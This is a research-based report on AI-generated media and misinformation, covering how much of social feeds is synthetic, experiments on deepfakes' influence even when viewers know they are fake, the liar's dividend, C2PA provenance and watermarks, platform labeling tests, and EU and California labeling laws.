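Someone who avoids half of the fakes will believe fewer of them overall unless they become twice as likely to believe each of the others, but avoiding only a tenth brings no benefit if they become 11 percent more likely to believe the rest. None of the trials found people becoming much more gullible on average, so a large cut in news and social media probably reduces the number of false things a person believes. The main drawback is that they also miss true information.

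### How much of a feed is synthetic

Reliable figures for ordinary users' feeds are scarce. The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* reports a May 2026 test by Kapwing, a company that makes video tools. Of 500 videos that TikTok showed to a new account, Kapwing classed nearly 60 percent as "AI slop", meaning low-quality, mass-produced AI content. It also examined more than 10,000 videos in 20 categories, and in one children's hashtag it judged 97 out of 100 to be AI-generated. The classification was subjective, and TikTok's recommendations may change.

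Stat Significant's *How Much of the Internet Is AI Slop?* reports that Kapwing had earlier put the AI-made share of short YouTube videos at 21 percent. A new account has no viewing history, so its feed may look quite different from the feed of an account somebody has used for years.

Some figures for AI-generated text are based on what people actually saw. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* reports that Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI writing, analyzed about a million posts that users of its browser extension saw and agreed to share. Pangram classed 13.8 percent of them as AI-generated, a figure quoted in *As social networks fill up with AI slop*. The rate varied widely by platform and length. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* gives 41 percent for long LinkedIn posts, while 98 percent of Reddit replies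 were human-written. A similar count for video would be the best guide to how many synthetic clips people could avoid by cutting back.

If 60 percent of the clips in a feed really were synthetic, viewers as accurate as the average participant in Xue and colleagues' study would be right about 72 percent of the time when they called a video AI-made. If only 5 percent were synthetic, they would be right 8 percent of the time. But a cartoon cat or a fantasy landscape doesn't mislead anyone about the news, so the share of deepfakes and other deceptive clips must be lower than the share of slop, perhaps far lower.

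These figures still affect the tradeoff. A person loses little true information by giving up a recommendation feed that is mostly slop, but a great deal by giving up a newspaper. The two choices are easy to treat as the same habit because they may take equal willpower and free up equal time.

### Choosing which sources to drop

Cutting out selected sources works well only if the same sources keep supplying fakes. That is a fair assumption about a website that has published false stories for years. It is less safe with synthetic media, because anyone can open an account and post a convincing clip within the hour. Someone who blocks bad accounts one by one will therefore always miss the newest ones.

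A list of sources to keep avoids this problem, because a person who gets breaking news only from a few outlets chosen beforehand never has to identify the new accounts. The list is harder to stick to on platforms, where many feeds mix recommended posts from strangers with posts from the accounts a person follows. It also fails if one of the chosen outlets is fooled, and the person will miss real footage from witnesses until an outlet publishes it.

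In private messages, the unreliable source may be an uncle or a group of old schoolfriends, who are socially harder to mute than a website. Turning off automatic downloads, as in the Brazilian trial, is gentler because the user stays in the chat and can still read what people write.

People don't always choose news sources for their reliability. *How partisans change their news habits when the headlines look bad* (Petrova, 2026) describes research on Americans' browsing in which both Democrats and Republicans changed their habits when the news was bad for their party. Some avoided serious news, some stopped reading early and others moved to outlets that shared their politics. Someone who unfollows an outlet on such a day may think they are avoiding misinformation when they are avoiding unwelcome facts. It is safer to choose outlets on an ordinary day, based on their record of errors and corrections.

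UC Davis' *Does Following News on Social Media Help People Tell Fact from Fiction?* reports that Wojcieszak thinks adding verified news could do more good than cutting out junk. The trial in France and Germany showed that adding news helps, but no group cut out junk, so we can't tell from it which works better. A direct comparison would randomly assign people to mute unreliable sources, follow reliable ones, do both or do neither. The researchers would need to record each person's feed and have someone count the synthetic and deceptive clips, instead of relying on what people remember. They could also use the recordings to check whether the platform replaced posts from muted accounts with something worse.

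### Deciding quickly what to ignore

Some doubtful clips will reach even people who choose their sources carefully. The Week's *Critical ignoring* distinguishes critical thinking, which means analyzing information, from critical ignoring, which means deciding what to analyze. Sander van der Linden, a professor of social psychology, told the BBC that critical ignoring will become more important as AI slop spreads, because it's sometimes better to ignore low-quality material.

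How well ignoring suspicious clips protects people from synthetic media depends on the clue they use. People who ignore only clips that look artificial won't catch convincing fakes. Ignoring startling clips from unfamiliar accounts doesn't depend on how the video looks, so better video generators don't make it less effective. Lateral reading can settle some of the doubtful cases.

People who ignore a clip also don't have to decide whether it is real. If they wrongly call real footage fake, they end up with a false belief. Ignoring it only delays learning about the event, and if the event matters, they will probably hear of it from a better source. Ignoring real footage is therefore the less harmful mistake, as long as they don't come to treat "I ignored it" as "it was fake". None of the trials above tested whether people can keep to such a rule when a clip is alarming or funny.

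The rule also has to allow for whether the event affects the viewer personally. Someone in another country could have scrolled past the Riyadh clip and read about the attack the next morning without losing anything, but someone whose sister worked in the tower would have had good reason to stop, and should have called her.

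## Influence that survives disbelief, and doubt about real footage

A person can stop, check a clip, correctly decide that it is fake and still think worse of whoever appears in it. In several recent experiments, deepfake videos influenced viewers who knew or suspected that they were fake. Caution can also do harm, because some measures against misinformation make people doubt true claims as well as false ones. Anyone caught on camera can exploit that doubt by calling real footage fake.

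### Viewers who know the video is fake

For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made their own deepfakes so that no participant could have seen them before. In two of their three experiments, Americans watched a one-minute video in which a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admitted taking a bribe. Some saw a real recording of an actor, and others saw a deepfake that used the same script and a swapped face. A control group saw the real recording with slot-machine noise covering the incriminating words. Everyone then rated whether the official was guilty of a crime, from −3 ("definitely not") to 3 ("definitely yes"), where 0 meant "impossible to say".

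The second experiment, with 275 people, compared two kinds of warning.

| Warning before the video | Guilt rating after the deepfake | Guilt rating after the real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| Deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| This video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The control group's average guilt rating was −0.29, so without a warning the deepfake raised the rating by about 2.4 points. It still raised the rating by 0.9 points when people had just read that this particular video was a deepfake. The warning removed a little over 60 percent of the effect.

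Some people may not have believed the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at those who said afterward that the video was a deepfake. In the first experiment, 28 of these 52 people still judged the official guilty because of what the video showed, compared with 12 of the 100 people in the control group. In the third experiment, an AI-generated vegan influencer confessed to eating meat, and 15 of the 30 people who knew the video was fake believed the confession.

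These proportions may be higher than they would be in real life. The official and the influencer existed only in the experiments, so some participants may have answered as they would about a character in a film. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out, although no participant's written explanation showed that kind of confusion.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found the same pattern with an accusation instead of a confession. In each of two experiments, 1,250 British participants read about a fictional hit-and-run accident, and most then watched an AI-generated witness name a local politician as the driver. Participants who received a deepfake warning thought the politician less likely to be guilty than unwarned viewers did, but more likely than people who had only read about the accident.

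In the second experiment, a voiceover told some participants that the witness had fraud convictions. Even together, the voiceover and the warning removed only about half of the deepfake's effect. But the warning said the content was "likely to be false", so people who remained slightly suspicious of the politician were not necessarily ignoring it.

Real politicians can also lose support. Michael Hameleers and three colleagues surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times over about a week in 2021 for *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes the videos. Americans saw either a genuine address or a deepfake in which Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathize with the people who had stormed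 the US Capitol. In the Dutch deepfake, the moderate Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma gave an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

Viewers in both countries found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine videos, yet their opinions of the politicians fell. The drop was largest among the politicians' own supporters, since the opinions of people who already disliked them could not fall much further. A fact-check straight after the video made people believe it even less but did not repair the politician's reputation, and media literacy tips beforehand had almost no effect. Americans who saw the deepfake twice thought still worse of Pelosi, though they found it no more believable.

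Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week, which is reassuring about a single clip but less so about a campaign that releases a new one every few days. Both deepfakes also had small visual glitches and showed the politicians saying wildly uncharacteristic things, so the results provide little evidence about subtle fakes, which fewer people would doubt.

A deepfake can change factual beliefs as well as feelings. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, showed 802 Austrians one of four videos of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One was an authentic interview about Christian values. The other three supported a false claim that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine:

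- the authentic video with a false caption
- a "cheapfake", which added words from her other interviews by ordinary editing
- a deepfake in which an imitator's voice said that Christian refugees were particularly welcome

Participants rated the deepfake about one point less credible than the authentic video on a seven-point scale. Even so, those who saw it agreed more strongly that she wanted to give preference to Christian refugees (4.01, compared with 3.47) and rated her integrity lower (3.54, compared with 4.06). Three other false beliefs, about EU policy and politicians in general, did not change significantly.

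A test that measures only whether people can spot a fake would count most of these viewers as protected. The experiments with warnings were also easier than real life in one respect, because people learned that the video was fake before they watched it, while someone who looks up a clip has usually watched it already.

### Removing the impression

Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, in which false information keeps affecting people's reasoning after a clear correction. One explanation, which Spearing and colleagues discuss, is that people dislike gaps in their understanding of an event. If they reject the witness's accusation, they no longer know who was driving, so they keep using the only answer they have.

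If that is right, learning what really happened should reduce a fake clip's influence more than learning only that the clip is fake. A photograph of the PIF Tower standing intact in Riyadh gives the viewer something to believe instead, which a detector's "AI-generated" label does not. Spearing and colleagues never told participants who the real driver was, so their experiments didn't test this. The explanation also fits an unsolved accident better than a politician's speech, because a viewer who rejects a fake speech has no event left to explain.

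A thorough explanation may be enough to undo a deepfake's influence. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), researchers tested homemade deepfakes, synthetic audio and text on 443 people. The deepfakes gave some people false memories of invented political scandals and in some cases lowered their stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20 percent. A follow-up with 300 people found no lasting measurable change in beliefs or memories after the researchers explained the deception. But the explanation came from the people who had made the fakes, which is much more convincing than a label or a stranger's comment under a post.

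People who never see a clip have no impression of it to remove. Tests of accuracy don't measure this advantage of reduced exposure, which is also a reason not to rewatch a clip just to look for flaws.

### Doubt that spreads to true claims

*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested whether common measures against misinformation also reduce belief in true claims. The researchers showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong two mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation. Each measure had a standard version and one intended to cause less doubt. Participants then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims.

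The table shows how each measure changed these ratings compared with a control group. A dash means the researchers reported no statistically significant change.

| Measure | False claims, US | True claims, US | False claims, Poland | True claims, Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check focused on who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 | −0.21 | – |
| Fact-check focused on the claim (revised) | −0.37 | – | −0.29 | −0.16 |
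| Tips on spotting fake news | −0.14 | – | – | – |
| Tips on spotting bias (revised) | – | −0.10 | – | −0.16 |
| News coverage of misinformation | −0.14 | −0.13 | – | −0.13 |
| The same coverage with context (revised) | −0.27 | −0.13 | – | −0.14 |

All the measures except the ordinary tips on spotting fake news made people more doubtful of true claims in at least one country. The tips on bias, which were meant to be an improvement, increased this doubt in both countries without clearly reducing belief in false claims. No measure had a significant effect in Hong Kong, perhaps because the participants there were younger.

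Discernment improved only in the United States, and only with the two kinds of fact-check. In Poland, the standard news coverage made it worse. Hoes and colleagues find the added doubt worrying because most people see far more reliable news than misinformation.

When the American participants answered questions again a week later, all of the effects had disappeared, both good and bad. A single warning is therefore unlikely to leave someone permanently cynical. But a person who tells themselves every day that anything could be fake keeps renewing the doubt, and nobody in this study did that.

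In the bribery experiment, the warning that deepfakes exist is close to what a wary person might tell themselves. It made participants less sure of the official's guilt even when the video was real, but no more likely to think the video was a deepfake. On average, the warning reduced the deepfake's influence about twice as much as the real video's, but the difference could be due to chance. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such general warnings.

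More specific exercises can avoid the problem. In the replication by Geissler and colleagues, tips with example images did not change accuracy on real images, and US intelligence analysts became better at recognizing real images after half an hour of training. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) had one group rate how realistic and surprising each picture was, and how much evidence it gave for its headline, before judging the headlines, while another group judged the headlines straight away.

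| Average belief (0 to 10) | Headlines only | After rating the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| False headlines with AI images | 4.41 | 4.14 |
| True headlines with real images | 4.78 | 4.81 |

The difference for false headlines is small, and the groups came from separate experiments instead of being randomly assigned within one. Still, the result suggests that "how much does this picture prove?" is a better question than "could this be fake?", which applies equally to every clip. The first question can give someone a reason to accept a true item as well as to reject a false one.

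### The liar's dividend

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit someone gets by dismissing real evidence as fake. The Brennan Center's *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend* explains their argument that, as people learn how realistic deepfakes have become, a false claim that real footage is AI-generated becomes easier to believe.

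In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five survey experiments with over 15,000 American adults to test whether politicians benefit from falsely calling real scandals misinformation. In one example from their Brookings summary, *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, 44 percent of people who had read about a politician's scandal said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who then read a false claim that the story was misinformation. The lie worked even on supporters of the other party, but it mostly had no detectable effect when people had seen the scandal on video.

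In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) suspected that video no longer offers this protection. They note that about half of the videos in the earlier experiments were somewhat familiar to participants, which may have made a denial harder to believe. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two US state politicians slurring their words, and asked them to imagine seeing it with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false statement that the clip was a deepfake.

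| Average rating (1 to 7) | After an apology | After the deepfake claim |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability, politician A | 2.97 | 4.39 |
| Leadership ability, politician B | 3.01 | 4.07 |
| Belief that the clip was manipulated, politician A | 4.09 | 5.21 |
| Belief that the clip was manipulated, politician B | 3.32 | 4.12 |

Lying clearly worked better than apologizing, but the experiment probably overstates the liar's dividend. An apology confirms the accusation and may itself lower people's opinion of the politician, and the experiment had no comparison group in which the politician stayed silent. Only about a sixth of the liar's advantage in leadership ratings came from people believing the clip was manipulated. The participants also knew little about the politicians and couldn't vote for them.

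In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, some participants read a false warning that the real video was a deepfake. In the bribery experiment, these participants were more likely to think the video was fake than people who had read the general warning, but their average guilt rating was still 1.29, far above the control group's −0.29. In the vegan experiment, the false warning had no significant effect on either judgment. Real video therefore still influences people considerably, though a denial can sometimes reduce its influence.

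Real footage may also lose credibility without anyone lying about it. LeeYouk (2026) argues in *Unspectacular Feed* that dramatic AI scenes of war and disaster can lead people to expect more dramatic destruction, so that authentic footage seems too ordinary. One of the four social media viewers interviewed for the project reported increasingly assuming that content was synthetic.

How much doubt is reasonable depends on how common fakes are and how well the viewer can check for them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as a probability, namely the remaining chance that a real recording is fake from the point of view of someone whose check found nothing wrong. In a simple version, let *p* be the share of such recordings that the viewer thinks are fake, *s* the share of fakes that the check catches, and *f* the share of real recordings that it wrongly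 flags. The remaining chance is then:

*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

The table compares two viewers. One judges by eye, as accurately as the average participant in Xue and colleagues' study. The other uses a hypothetical check that catches 95 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of real recordings.

| Share of such clips the viewer thinks are fake | Room for a denial, judging by eye | Room for a denial, with the better check |
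|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 13% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 38% | 5% |

Alarming people about deepfakes moves them down the table. If they have no better way to check a clip, a politician's denial of real footage becomes much more plausible, even to someone who reasons perfectly. Giving people a reliable way to confirm real footage moves them to the right-hand column, where a denial is not very plausible in any row.

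### Whether synthetic visuals persuade more than text

Some researchers think concern about fake images and video is excessive. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a Swiss-based scientific consortium, reviewed 60 effect estimates from 24 randomized trials with more than 33,000 participants. Two of its scientists wrote in Tech Policy Press that AI-generated text is a more immediate and persuasive risk than AI visuals. They said people have become harder to fool with AI images but often find false AI-written text more credible than true information. The advance information that worked consistently in the review reduced the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations.

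This is the broadest evidence available, but it has two important limits here. First, the scientists admit that research takes years while generators change in months, and their examples of people's growing resistance involve cruder fakes, such as hands with seven fingers. Viewers in the study by Sarfraz and colleagues missed most of the clips made with Veo 3. Second, a fake can influence people even when they find it hard to believe, as the experiments with Pelosi, Buma and von der Leyen showed.

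In direct comparisons, visuals had at most a modest advantage over text. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, deepfakes were not consistently more effective than text. In *Beyond textual disinformation*, Hameleers and van der Meer tested two false stories on 982 Americans in December 2023, using text, AI-generated stills or real video taken out of context. The real video was more credible and engaging than text for a story about a peace deal between Russia and Ukraine, but format made no difference for a story about the missing airliner MH370. The AI stills rarely did better than text or video, and fact-checks worked about equally well in every format.

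That experiment compared real video with synthetic still images, so it can't show how AI video would have done. The Austrian experiment compared misused real video with a deepfake, and the ranking depended on the measure. People found the miscaptioned video more credible than the deepfake, but only the cheapfake and the deepfake significantly increased the false belief about von der Leyen.

Realism does seem to matter among AI images. In the study by Guo, Zhong and Hu, each extra point of realism on the 11-point scale went with 0.36 points more belief in a false headline, and each extra point of evidence with 0.29 points more. Participants rated each picture's realism before they saw its headline, so the headline can't have influenced the rating. But the plausibility of the pictured event could have increased both the picture's apparent realism and belief in the headline.

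This finding is compatible with the skeptics' view because every headline had a picture, so the study didn't compare images with text alone. The finding suggests that better generators will make false stories more convincing than the crude AI images of a few years ago did. Telling people that a headline was false reduced their belief from 4.14 to 2.13, regardless of how realistic the picture was.

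The same false claim can appear as text, as old footage with a new caption, or as a deepfake, so a habit that applies only to clips that look AI-generated would miss a large part of the problem.

### Scoring a habit by both kinds of error

A habit should get credit for each false belief it prevents and lose credit for each true belief it destroys, with both weighted by how much harm the mistake would do. Suppose that a share *q* of the items someone sees are false, and that the habit lowers belief in false items by *a* and in true items by *b*. It does more good than harm if believing a false item is worse than rejecting a true one by a factor of more than:

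(1 − *q*)*b* / (*qa*)

The table applies this to some of the measures above, assuming that harm rises in proportion to the change in ratings or accuracy and that the average results hold outside the experiments.

| Measure | Factor needed if 5% of items are false | Factor needed if 50% are false |
|---|---|---|
| US fact-check focused on who made the claim | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| Polish fact-check focused on the claim | 10.4 | 0.5 |
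| Tips with example AI images, Geissler and colleagues' first study | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Rating the picture before judging the headline | 0 | 0 |

In an ordinary feed, the US fact-check would be worthwhile only if believing a falsehood were about six times as harmful as rejecting a truth. Among items that already seem doubtful, it would be worthwhile even if rejecting a truth were more harmful. The case for rating the picture first doesn't depend on how the two harms compare, because doing so did not reduce belief in true headlines, though that result still needs a randomized test. The tips on spotting bias would not be worthwhile however the harms compare, because they somewhat reduced true belief and had no clear benefit.

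The score should measure what people believe about the event or person, as well as whether they identify the file correctly. A viewer who calls the Pelosi video fake but thinks less of her anyway has been only partly protected. Someone who correctly says a real clip is not AI-generated but believes its false caption has not been protected at all. "I don't know" should be its own category, with a small penalty for any delay it causes.

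How much weight to give each kind of error depends on what the clip would lead someone to do. If a video shows a wildfire approaching their street, dismissing a real one could be fatal, while believing a fake might waste an evening, so they should prepare to leave while they check. If a video shows a neighbor confessing to a crime, believing a fake could ruin an innocent person's reputation, and waiting a day before judging will usually do the viewer no harm.

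## Provenance signals and labels

Provenance is a record of where a file came from and how it was edited, carried by signed metadata or a watermark. It could spare viewers from judging a clip by eye or waiting for a fact-check, and it can help show that real footage is authentic as well as expose fakes. But the record is often lost before a clip reaches anyone's feed. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) posted AI-generated files to four platforms as a test, and the platforms labeled 61 percent of them. The researchers also searched for subjects such as war and floods, and only a third of the deepfakes they found carried a platform's label.

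### How a file gets signed

Content Credentials are the best-known signed record. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes camera makers, news organizations and AI companies. The process has five steps:

1. The camera or AI generator writes a manifest, a list of statements about the file, such as which tool made it, when, and whether AI was involved.
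2. It computes a hash of the picture or video and puts it in the manifest. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from data, and changing even one pixel gives a different hash.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have, and attaches a certificate that names the signer.
4. An editing program that supports the standard adds a manifest of its own, which lists the changes, keeps the earlier manifest as history, and carries a new hash and signature.
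5. The viewer's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature against the certificate, and checks whether it trusts whoever issued the certificate.

If the hashes don't match, the file changed after the last signature, but the software can't determine what changed or whether it matters. An editing program that doesn't support the standard may discard the manifest, leaving a file that looks as if it was never signed.

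### Watermarks inside the picture

An invisible watermark is a pattern in the picture or sound itself. In a simplified version, a program makes every pixel slightly brighter or darker according to a secret pattern, and a matching detector looks for that pattern. A single pixel tells the detector nothing, because the picture's own variation is much larger than the change, but the changes add up. If *N* pixels each shift by *δ*, and brightness normally varies with a standard deviation of *σ*, the pattern stands out from chance by this many standard deviations:

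*δ*√*N* / *σ*

On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, a pattern that shifts each pixel by one step is invisible. In an image of a million pixels whose brightness has a standard deviation (*σ*) of 50, a detector can still find that pattern at 20 standard deviations above what chance would produce. Cropping the image to a quarter of its area lowers this to 10, which is more than enough if the detector can align what remains with the pattern.

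SynthID, Google's watermark, uses trained neural networks instead of a fixed pattern. Chomnalez and Marchl report Google's claim that it designed SynthID to withstand changes such as cropping. They removed the visible watermark from five images made with Google's own generator, and Gemini still recognized all five. A determined person can also damage an invisible watermark, and only people with access to the right detector can read it.

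| Signal | After a screenshot | After a platform re-encodes the file |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary metadata (unsigned text in the file) | Lost | Often lost |
| Content Credentials | Lost | Lost, or the hash no longer matches |
| Invisible watermark | Often survives | Often survives |
| Visible watermark | Survives unless someone crops or erases it | Survives |

The differences arise because a screenshot copies only the pixels. Some systems combine the two approaches, using a watermark in the picture to find a copy of the manifest stored online.

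### What each signal proves

The California law *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) defines a digital signature as a method that identifies whoever "attests to the information provided in the signed section." A valid signature shows who vouched for the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the scene is what it seems to be. A signing camera pointed at a screen playing a deepfake will produce a correctly signed recording of the deepfake.

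Real footage with a false caption would also pass the check. The old video of a strike in Gaza that circulated as an Iranian strike on Israel could have had valid credentials. The date in the manifest would have shown that the video was old, but only to viewers who opened the manifest.

A SynthID watermark shows that a tool using SynthID made or altered at least part of the picture, but not that the picture is misleading. A real photograph that someone has tidied up with an AI editor may carry the same mark as an invented one. A liar could therefore run an authentic photograph through such an editor and then point to the watermark as evidence that the whole scene is fake.

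The absence of camera credentials is currently almost no evidence that a clip is fake. If a clip is as likely to be real as fake, and 1 percent of real clips and no fakes carry a camera's signature, then finding no signature raises the chance that the clip is fake from 50 percent to 50.3 percent. If 90 percent of real clips were signed, the chance would rise to 91 percent. Until most cameras sign their files and most platforms preserve the signatures, most of the footage that people distrust for being unsigned will be real.

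### From the generator to the feed

Rijsbosch and colleagues followed AI-generated files through this process on September 21, 2026. They asked ten popular AI tools for a realistic picture or video of a person walking down a street and got 17 files. Fifteen carried a machine-readable signal. Six of the ten tools attached Content Credentials, and files from three (Google's Gemini, OpenAI's tools and Runway) carried SynthID. Luma's files had only a visible watermark. People who want to deceive can choose a tool that adds no signal.

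People can remove provenance signals by accident, just by saving a file. In a quick test of OpenAI's Sora reported in The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, the download button kept the Content Credentials, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a video without them. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found that cropping an AI video or saving it to a laptop before posting it also removed the metadata that many platforms look for. Removing Sora's visible logo takes more effort, but tutorials appeared on YouTube, Reddit and TikTok within a week of the app's release, according to Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025).

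Platforms also remove provenance signals. The Washington Post posted a Sora video with intact Content Credentials to eight social platforms. None of them kept the credentials or let users see them, and only YouTube showed any sign that the video was AI-generated, according to an extract in the AI Incident Database.

A platform can discard the credentials and still show a label if it reads them first. Three tests measured how often this happens:

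| Test | What the testers posted | Share labeled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on five platforms | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files on up to four platforms | 61% overall, from 41% on X to 82% on Instagram |

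The two earlier tests come from Indicator's *Tech platforms fail to label AI content* and *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. Labeling has probably improved, since Indicator's second test found progress on every platform except Instagram. Instagram's apparent jump to 82 percent is harder to interpret because Rijsbosch and colleagues used more tools and far fewer files than Indicator did.

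Many of the failures happen because companies write and read different signals. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from the news metadata standards body IPTC, explains that Meta's generator records AI use in an ordinary metadata field. Instagram recognized some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Pinterest read OpenAI's Content Credentials but not Google's. In the September test, OpenAI's files carried metadata, Content Credentials, SynthID and a signal for OpenAI's own checking tool, but TikTok labeled neither file and YouTube missed the video.

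All of these testers wanted the platforms to succeed, but someone trying to pass off a fake would strip the signals first. The 61 percent figure is therefore closer to a best case than a typical one.

When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts, most of the original signals were gone, but those that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools can read had survived. TikTok also added its own Content Credentials to files it had labeled. If a platform doesn't do this, a labeled clip that someone downloads and posts elsewhere may lose both its label and its provenance record.

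Researchers collected more than 10,000 of other people's posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and examined 500 by hand. They counted any realistic synthetic scene that could pass for a genuine recording as a deepfake, which is broader than the usual meaning. Of 400 posts found with keywords about risky subjects, 43 were deepfakes, and 14 of those had a platform label. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views.

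The true rate may be lower, because the researchers counted only posts with clear signs of being synthetic and could have missed the best fakes. But five posts in which they found no clear signs carried an AI label. Unless those labels were wrong, labels sometimes identify fakes that careful viewers miss.

A missing label is weak evidence that a clip is real. If a third of fakes carry labels and no real clips do, an unlabeled clip that otherwise seems equally likely to be real or fake still has a 40 percent chance of being fake. If platforms labeled 95 percent of fakes, that chance would fall to about 5 percent.

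### What the law requires

Two laws now address the gaps in labeling between AI generators and feeds. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI generator providers to add machine-readable marks to their output, and requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose this visibly. California's AI Transparency Act covers generators, platforms and cameras, with different starting dates.

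| Date | Duty |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | EU: new AI systems must mark their output, and users must disclose deepfakes. California: large AI providers must embed a hidden disclosure, offer users a visible one and provide a free detection tool. |
| September 30, 2026 | California: the rules extend to smaller providers, and the duty to offer a visible disclosure ends. |
| December 2, 2026 | EU: AI systems that were on the market before August 2 must mark their output too. |
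| January 1, 2027 | California: large platforms must detect provenance data, show it to users and not knowingly strip it. |
| January 1, 2028 | California: new models of cameras, phones and recorders must embed provenance data by default. |

The EU dates appear in the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026) and Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The September test took place while older systems still had time to comply, so it can't show how well the marking rule works.

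The EU's disclosure rule has a large exception for people acting in a purely personal, nonprofessional capacity. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that this could cover many people who post AI content on social media. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to reduce serious risks. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to do so but doesn't strictly require them.

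California changed its AI disclosure rules less than two months after they took effect, as Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describe. The new law, SB 1000, removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so it applies to any provider whose generator is publicly accessible in the state. The hidden disclosure must name the provider and the system, give the time and date, and be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. Providers must also offer a free tool that reads the disclosure.

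Because the required disclosure is hidden, viewers depend on a platform to display it or have to run the tool themselves. The 2027 duty for platforms matters most for this reason. The 2025 law that created it requires platforms with more than two million monthly users to tell people whether provenance data exists and let them inspect it. Each day of violation can cost a platform $5,000. The duty doesn't help with a file that lost its provenance data before upload.

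The 2028 duty would gradually make missing camera credentials more informative. It applies only to devices first produced for sale from that year on, and people keep phones and cameras for years, so most real footage will remain unsigned well after 2028.

### Labels about origin and labels about harm

Researchers distinguish process labels, which describe how a picture was made, from harm labels, which warn that it may mislead. "AI-generated" applies to a harmless fantasy landscape as well as a fake picture of an arrest, while "manipulated" or "could mislead people" suggests that something is wrong.

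*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post with an AI image that fact-checkers or journalists had found misleading. The post had either no label or one of several labels. Participants said how likely they were to share or like it, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed its main claim.

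| Label | Change in belief, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| AI-generated (first experiment) | −0.14 |
| False (first experiment) | −0.23 |
| Manipulated (first experiment) | −0.27 |
| Altered, and could mislead (second experiment) | −0.28 |
| AI-generated, and could mislead (second experiment) | −0.34 |

Every label reduced belief, so people treat "AI-generated" as a reason for doubt even though the label doesn't indicate whether the claim is true. Adding a warning about harm strengthened the effect, but the combined effect was no greater than the sum of the label's and the warning's separate effects. Labels that only identified the picture as AI-made had little effect on people's intentions to share or interact with the post.

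All the posts were misleading, so the experiments can't show how the labels would affect honest uses of AI. A process label on an illustration of a true story might reduce belief in the story just as much.

In *Labeling Synthetic Content*, Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) tested ten label designs on 911 people, varying the tone, the color and icon, the position and the amount of detail. Labels made people more likely to think the content was AI-generated, as a process label should, but did not significantly change whether they said they would like, comment on or share it. How much people trusted a label depended on its design.

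A label's wording has to match its purpose. Gamage and colleagues cite research in which people most consistently associated "AI-generated" with content made by AI, but "manipulated" and "not real" worked better as labels for misleading content. A platform can justify an "AI-generated" label by automatically reading a watermark, but labeling content as misleading requires someone to judge the claim, as with fact-check labels and crowd-written notes.

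### How labels can mislead

The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible* describes a 2026 study in which 433 people rated eight short posts about health and food. GPT-4 wrote the posts in the style of the Chinese platform Weibo. Some were accurate and others imitated common rumors. A label saying that a detector had found the text to be AI-generated made the accurate posts seem less credible and the false ones more credible.

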